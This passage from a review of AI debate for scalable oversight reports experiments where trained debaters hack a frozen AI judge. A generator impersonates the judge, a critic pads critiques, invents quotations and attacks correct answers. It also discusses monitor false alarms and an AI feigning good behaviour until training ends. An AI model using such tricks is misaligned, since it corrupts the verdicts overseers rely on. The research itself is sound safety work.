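| One answer each, then a vote | 99.0%, 3 model calls | 94.4%, 3 model calls |
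| Five rounds of debate | 99.0%, 15 calls | 93.8%, 15 calls |
| Debate with the Wald test | 97.0%, 4 calls | 94.2%, 32 calls |

On the mathematics problems, the test saved nearly three quarters of the calls of a five-round debate, but a plain vote used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. On the academic questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit. The average agreement score was 0.93 when the group was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so it didn't help the test distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

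Morandi argues that the test worked correctly here because it found no good reason to stop, which is partly fair. But the 40 trial questions used to set up the test had already shown that the scores were useless, so a vote would have been more sensible than eight rounds of debate. Forty questions may also be too few to learn what a wrong debate looks like. At the accuracy these debates later reached, 40 questions would yield only two or three wrong answers in the academic set and probably no more than one in mathematics.

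*Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a related test that gathers evidence from readable rules about an agent's behaviour, such as how many tool calls it has made. Its monitor can't intervene before the agent's 50th step, and most debates would be over by then. Short debates are a general difficulty for sequential tests because they provide few observations.

### Answering or asking a person

Another way to decide is to compare a debate with earlier ones. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) first ran debates among three different models on questions with known answers. After each round they recorded how strongly the group favoured its leading answer and how far ahead of the next answer it was.

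For a new question, the system looks up the earlier debates that were most similar at the same stage and counts how many had the right answer. It then subtracts an allowance for differences between the debates and another for the limited sample size. If the result is above a set threshold, the system gives the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and after four rounds the question goes to a person.

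This method works better than the Wald test when agents copy one another. If agents that agree quickly are often wrong, that pattern will appear in the earlier debates, and the mathematics holds however the rounds within a debate depend on one another. But the new questions must resemble the old ones, and the agents must behave as they did before.

The table compares it with the rule of stopping when all agents agree. Each cell gives the share of questions the system answered itself, then its accuracy.

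| Questions | Stop when all agree | Compare with earlier debates |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 93.6%, 76.0% | 27.9%, 88.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 94.5%, 84.5% | 71.1%, 93.9% |
| School science | 99.0%, 95.9% | 75.5%, 97.1% |
| Mixed reasoning | 98.2%, 91.5% | 84.4%, 96.4% |

(The accuracy figures for the agreement rule appear to cover all questions, including the few on which the agents never agreed, so they may be a few points too low.)

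The system is more accurate mainly because it leaves the hard questions to people. When Wang and colleagues tuned a plain confidence threshold to answer the same share of questions, its accuracy was within half a point of the system's. They present the method's real advantage as a guarantee. The user sets a limit in advance on how often the system may give a wrong answer, and the method determines when to answer so that the system stays within it.

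However, the guarantees in this experiment were very loose. On all six sets of questions, the permitted error rate was higher than the debates' own error rate, so the system could have met the limit by answering everything. On the mixed reasoning questions, for example, it was allowed to give wrong answers to 33% of all questions, while the debates were wrong on only about 8%.

A tighter guarantee would need far more data. The allowance for sample size is

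√(log(T × m / δ) / 2k),

where T is the maximum number of rounds (4), m is the number of sample sizes the system tries (3), δ is the accepted chance that the estimate fails (0.03) and k is the number of earlier debates in the comparison. With the largest k in the experiment, 512, the allowance is about 0.08. So even if all 512 similar debates had ended with the right answer, the system could not certify the new one as more than about 92% reliable. To certify 99%, it would need roughly 30,000 similar debates, all of them right. For questions without an answer key, people would have to supply those verdicts.

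### How often would the checks interrupt a sound debate?

A check that is right 98% of the time sounds dependable, but a long debate gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose a debate has 40 turns, five checks examine each turn, and each check has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. That makes 200 checks, and the chance that none of them misfires is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%.

Fewer than one sound debate in 50 would finish without an interruption, and the average debate would have four false alarms. If each check is wrong only 0.1% of the time, about 82% of debates would finish without a false alarm. For 95% to do so, each check could be wrong only about once in 3,900 uses. Shorter debates would be interrupted less often. The Swedish example had four turns, and with five checks per turn and a 2% error rate, about 67% of such debates would finish without a false alarm.

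The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, a quotation check that can't handle curly apostrophes will misfire repeatedly on a debater that uses them, but not on one that doesn't. False alarms would then interrupt fewer debates than the calculation predicts, but would interrupt some of them repeatedly. They could also bias the result if one debater's style sets off the checks more often than the other's.

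Real monitors raise false alarms often enough to matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks on AI agents but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If each run contained 200 independent checks, a false-alarm rate of only about one in 580 per check would produce that figure.

A stricter trigger reduces false alarms but misses more problems. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop, using records of a coding agent's runs. At the strictest setting, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failed runs. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. But most of this agent's runs failed anyway, and a flagged run was only about 2% more likely to fail than a run picked at random (a reported lift of 1.02).

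The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does in response. In Nakatsu and Wang's experiment, a rejected message led to one rewrite. Their system also cut overlong messages at a character limit, which removed the end of 19 of 95 messages. Sending those back for shortening would have taken a little more computing but preserved whatever the agents had put last.

### Errors that pass every check

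Code can check a word count or whose turn it is fairly easily, but repetition is harder to check. In the sales experiment, the investor's code flagged a message if at least 72% of the distinct words across it and the previous message appeared in both. If two messages have 20 distinct words each and 17 in common, they share 17 of 23 words, or 74%, so the code flags the second one. With 16 in common, they share 16 of 24, or 67%, which is below the threshold.

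This rule did not fire in any of the 30 runs, although 12 of them ended in what Nakatsu and Wang call a polite loop, in which the agents kept making the same pitch in new words. Cruder rules, based on the type of pitch and the number of rejections, stopped those runs. A debater could also avoid a repetition check by rephrasing.

A missing source is easy to detect when debaters have to quote from a fixed text, but that check doesn't show whether a real quotation supports the claim. A check on the process may also reveal little about whether the answer is right. The seven-microsecond monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* withheld an agent's answer when the record contained signs of trouble, such as a failed tool call. In one comparison, it withheld answers on 186 tasks. An agent without the monitor got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor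 had picked tasks at random. The monitor caught failed tool calls quickly, but there was no sign that it could pick out wrong answers.

Triggers based on a model's confidence can fail in a similar way. Bailo compared one fast model's confidence on pairs of decisions, one right and one wrong. The model was more confident in the right decision 89% of the time, but only 52% of the time, about chance, when both decisions came from the same kind of situation. Its confidence was lower in the kinds of situation it handled badly, but within each kind it didn't show which decisions were wrong. A debate that used such a trigger would escalate difficult subjects and miss confident mistakes on easier ones.

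A subtle false premise can pass all of these checks. Suppose debater B had written, "A traffic law takes effect in the year parliament votes for it, and parliament approved right-hand traffic in 1963." The statement is short, arrives on time, repeats nothing and could come with a genuine quotation about the vote. Its first half is false, but comparing it with the article's wording would not reveal that. A language model might notice if the moderator asked it to examine every premise, but that would no longer be a fast, automatic check.

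## Does debate stay reliable when the debaters are trained to win?

Training debaters against a judge can make them more truthful, but it can also teach them to fool the judge. Experiments published in 2026 found both effects. In the most encouraging one, a weak AI judge stayed useful for much longer with a critic than without one, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

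Most debaters in the earlier experiments followed a prompt. They had never practised against their judge, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they intended the debaters to be trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong solutions, and most of those contain the phrase "it is well known that". A prompted debater uses the phrase occasionally. Training rewards the debater whenever the phrase helps it win, so it eventually puts the phrase in every wrong solution. The judge now accepts far more wrong solutions, although it hasn't changed. This is judge hacking, and experiments with prompted debaters can't show how bad it will get.

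The theorems about debate don't answer this question either, because they describe what happens when both sides play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol may let a judge certify that an answer is right without giving anyone a way to train a model that finds right answers.

If people will use the trained debater's answers without a debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, the accuracy of those answers matters more than the judge's accuracy.

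### The first trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about long texts by having them practise against themselves. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they made debaters more persuasive without training them.

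This early result was encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle. The experimenters assigned each debater one of two answers, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model choose better answers. Radhakrishnan had used the same arrangement in a 2023 project at Anthropic. The training method, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model to favour the better of two existing responses. Reinforcement learning gives a debater more chances to find a trick, because it keeps producing new attempts and scoring them.

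### A generator, a critic and a judge that never learns

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest test so far. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the scores. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy.

The task was competition mathematics. A *generator* writes a solution, a *critic* objects to it, and a judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

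A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both parts under different prompts and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay frozen. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the test problems. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon passes it. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of its successor.

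The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the other run, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect grader. In the debate and baseline runs, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

To see whether the generator was hacking the judge, they tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The formula is

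MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects.

An invented example shows how hacking changes these numbers. Suppose the generator gets 75 of 100 problems right. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.58. Later, it accepts 73 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones. The generator's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.95, although it still solves only 75 problems. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.19.

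In the baseline without a critic, reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What graded the solutions in training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
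| Answer key | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe the gain as 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The gain of two points sounds larger as a percentage, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

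Lasting accuracy matters more than peak accuracy. Someone with an answer key could stop training the baseline at its peak and lose only two points, but someone without one would see only the rising reward and would probably keep training long after the model had started to get worse.

Some of the benefit could come from slower learning, which might delay hacking even without a critic. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the generator.

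The transcripts suggest, though, that the critic changed what the generator learned. In the baseline, the generator began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared the problem flawed, but it didn't learn to impersonate the judge or a critic.

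A reflex thread could probably catch crude impersonation, since a program can look for text that claims to be a verdict. It would be less effective against an authoritative tone, and the generator might learn to impersonate more subtly.

### The word limit

The critic also exploited the judge, which tended to side with whichever player wrote more. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

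They restrained the critic by limiting the length of its critiques. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, stated the limit in the critic's prompt and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits kept the game balanced and led to similar peak accuracy.

A penalty on long messages, one of the simplest automatic rules in any of these systems, made the difference between a critic that overwhelmed the judge and one that helped it. Applying the penalty requires no understanding of mathematics and no judgment about whether an argument is good. The penalty is used during training, so the critic learns not to write long messages, whereas a gate would block them.

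Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may force a critic to leave out the part that would convince the judge. The limit also did not remove the incentive to bluff. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

After enough training, the critic's prompt also made little difference. By default, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early on, it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded because training didn't reward conceding. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic with adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

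### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The generator hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. With both, the generator trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and only a critic. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

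This is some of the best evidence that replies matter. Elasky and colleagues had found almost no benefit from speeches after the first critique, but they judged finished answers and left open whether later speeches help in training.

Before the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator answered in capital letters and accused the critic in turn, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematical details when it saw a rebuttal. An exact-match quotation check, like the reflex thread in the Swedish example, would have caught the invented quotations with almost no extra work. Kenton and colleagues didn't use one, so we don't know how much it would have helped or how the critic would have adapted.

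In another test, the prompt told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it stopped following the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the normal runs, with or without a critic. Accuracy recovered even when the weakened judge was paired with a critic instructed to mislead, although the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it.

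That result is reassuring about prompts but provides little evidence about an AI that has acquired a dishonest goal through training. Such an AI might notice that it is in training and behave well until training ends. Kenton and colleagues call their version a relatively mild test.

### When the critic fools the judge

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but the results were less good. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the debaters learned to hack the judge.

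The critic attacked every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake, and the judge increasingly rejected right answers. In debates where each side had two turns, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the closing speech, when the generator could no longer reply.

The generator improved even under such a judge because it learns from comparisons between its own attempts, so the judge only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The generator loses most debates, but a right answer is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject every answer, the generator would have nothing to learn from.

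A dishonest critic may be tolerable if people only intend to use the generator's answers, but not if they also want to use the critic or the judge after training, perhaps to review work that has no answer key.

Several differences in the set-up could explain why the two experiments diverged:

- The problems that Wells and colleagues used were easier, and their model could already solve and check most of them. A critic with few real errors to find has more reason to invent some. In the other experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising.
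- They limited each speech, including the reasoning behind it, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think this artificially weakened the model. They let their own debaters reason at length in private and restricted only what the critic could show the judge.
- Their main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models that got worse after reading debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A stronger judge gave in more slowly, but in the same way.

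The critic's closing speech can't be the full explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable. A moderator could still easily remove the advantage of speaking last by having both sides submit their closing statements at the same time.

Together, the two experiments show that the details of the protocol can determine whether training improves or ruins the judge's verdicts. But each team's main result comes from one kind of problem and a few runs, and the teams changed too many things at once to show which difference mattered most.

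### Does the critic need training at all?

If most of the trouble comes from critics learning to win, one remedy would be to leave them untrained. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Training is expensive, so they imitated it by selection. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. Then they calculated what would happen if each debater drew several candidates and used the one the judge scored highest.

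Suppose the judge has ranked the 50 solutions from worst (1) to best (50). If the generator draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that it ends up with the solution ranked k is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being drawn in one draw and about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) in ten. More draws therefore select more strongly for what the judge prefers, and the researchers can apply this selection to the generator and the critic separately. Even this substitute costs about $500 per problem.

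On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and debate added to the gain. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt, and letting the generator think for longer worked better than debate.

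In all three areas, an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected to beat the generator. If the same held in actual training, debate could use a frozen critic, which has no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. But in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator.

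These findings may be compatible. Selection picks the best of several answers to one problem, so it can't discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, but reinforcement learning can. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the model learned to please the judge on new problems more easily than it learned to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A frozen critic might therefore remain reliable when a generator draws ten answers, but fail after the generator has trained against it for thousands of steps.

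The Arcadia team doesn't consider its result conclusive. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before they found a real one. The judge also had to give its verdict without any written reasoning.

It may be easier to train a critic to identify correct answers than to convince a judge of them. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward the critic, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward instead depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that exposing a flaw to a human judge helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

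### Would a jury be harder to fool?

A debater that has learned one judge's weaknesses might fail against several judges with different ones. As with any vote, that depends on how often they make the same mistake. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel's error varies. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two, this variance is proportional to

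ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

With eight independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is an eighth of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 56% of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't bring it below half. If ρ is 1, the other seven judges don't reduce the variance at all.

The eight votes in the DeepMind experiment are a jury of this last kind, or close to it. They all came from one model, so averaging them reduced random errors but left every systematic weakness in place, and the generator in the baseline hacked all eight votes at once.

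Mixed juries should do better, but perhaps not by much. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels correctly judged whether answers were right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The gain was small because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, and nobody in that experiment was trying to fool them. A debater that trains against a whole jury is rewarded most for arguments that persuade every member, so it will tend to find the weaknesses they share. One precaution would be to keep some judges out of training and use them only to check the results. Carro and colleagues note that researchers have recommended using several judges for debate but have seldom tested the idea, and their own panels gave mixed results.

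### What happens as the debaters pull further ahead?

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge and the debaters were similar models with only a moderate gap in ability. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied wider gaps using four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate worked best of the four games at a fixed gap in ability, but oversight succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

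They measured the gap in Elo points, the system that ranks chess players. A player who is behind by D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is 24% for a gap of 200 points, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800. If every gain in general ability made an AI equally better at deceiving its overseer, oversight would fail very quickly. A good protocol has to weaken that link, so that a large lead in ability becomes only a small advantage in the debate. Debate seems to do this better than the alternatives tested, but not well enough to make the gap irrelevant.

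*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving, sets out what would have to be true for debate training to be enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, like those regulators demand for nuclear plants. In this one, debate solves "outer alignment", meaning that training rewards the behaviour people want. The argument needs three further ingredients, and the experiments with trained debaters bear on each.

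The sketch assumes *exploration guarantees*, meaning some assurance that training will find the winning strategies rather than stop at mediocre ones. Training fell short of this for the DeepMind debaters. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions against each other, neither the generator nor the critic improved consistently after about 40% of training, though the generator was still well below the accuracy reached with an answer key.

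It also assumes a solution to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is one candidate in theory. But in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it and found misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

Finally, the people who judge the debate must give good answers. A judge that sides with the longer critique clearly violates this assumption, and the word limit addresses only that known weakness.

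Even if all of this held, a model rewarded for honesty might learn to be honest only where it expects a judge to check.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning such systems is more or less beyond present human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation, signalled strong disagreement.

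The experiments with trained debaters are a good argument for Yudkowsky's pessimism. Kenton and colleagues could see that their baseline was failing because they had an answer key, and they chose the word limit after early runs went wrong. A company that trains a superhuman system on questions nobody can check would have neither advantage, and if the system were dangerous enough, the company might not get a second attempt. It would see the reward rise, just as it would if the training were succeeding, and competition would give it little reason to stop and investigate.

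In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving said that nobody has a strong argument that present methods will work, and that he expects a "phase shift" once models pass human intelligence. He wants more theoretical work, because experiments can only test models that aren't yet superhuman. A proof about a debate protocol applies however clever the debaters are, as long as its assumptions hold, and a proof that a method fails would give companies a reason to abandon it before they rely on it.

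Debate also differs from a fixed grader in that the critic improves along with the system it criticises. The judge only has to follow a dispute once the critic has narrowed it to a small point, so it doesn't have to keep up with either of them.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the assumptions behind the proofs can fail without warning. If trained debaters exploit a judge gradually, as they did in these experiments, researchers can measure the decline on questions with known answers and work out how large a gap in ability the protocol tolerates. But researchers using this method would miss the problem if a system exploited the judge only on questions that people cannot check.
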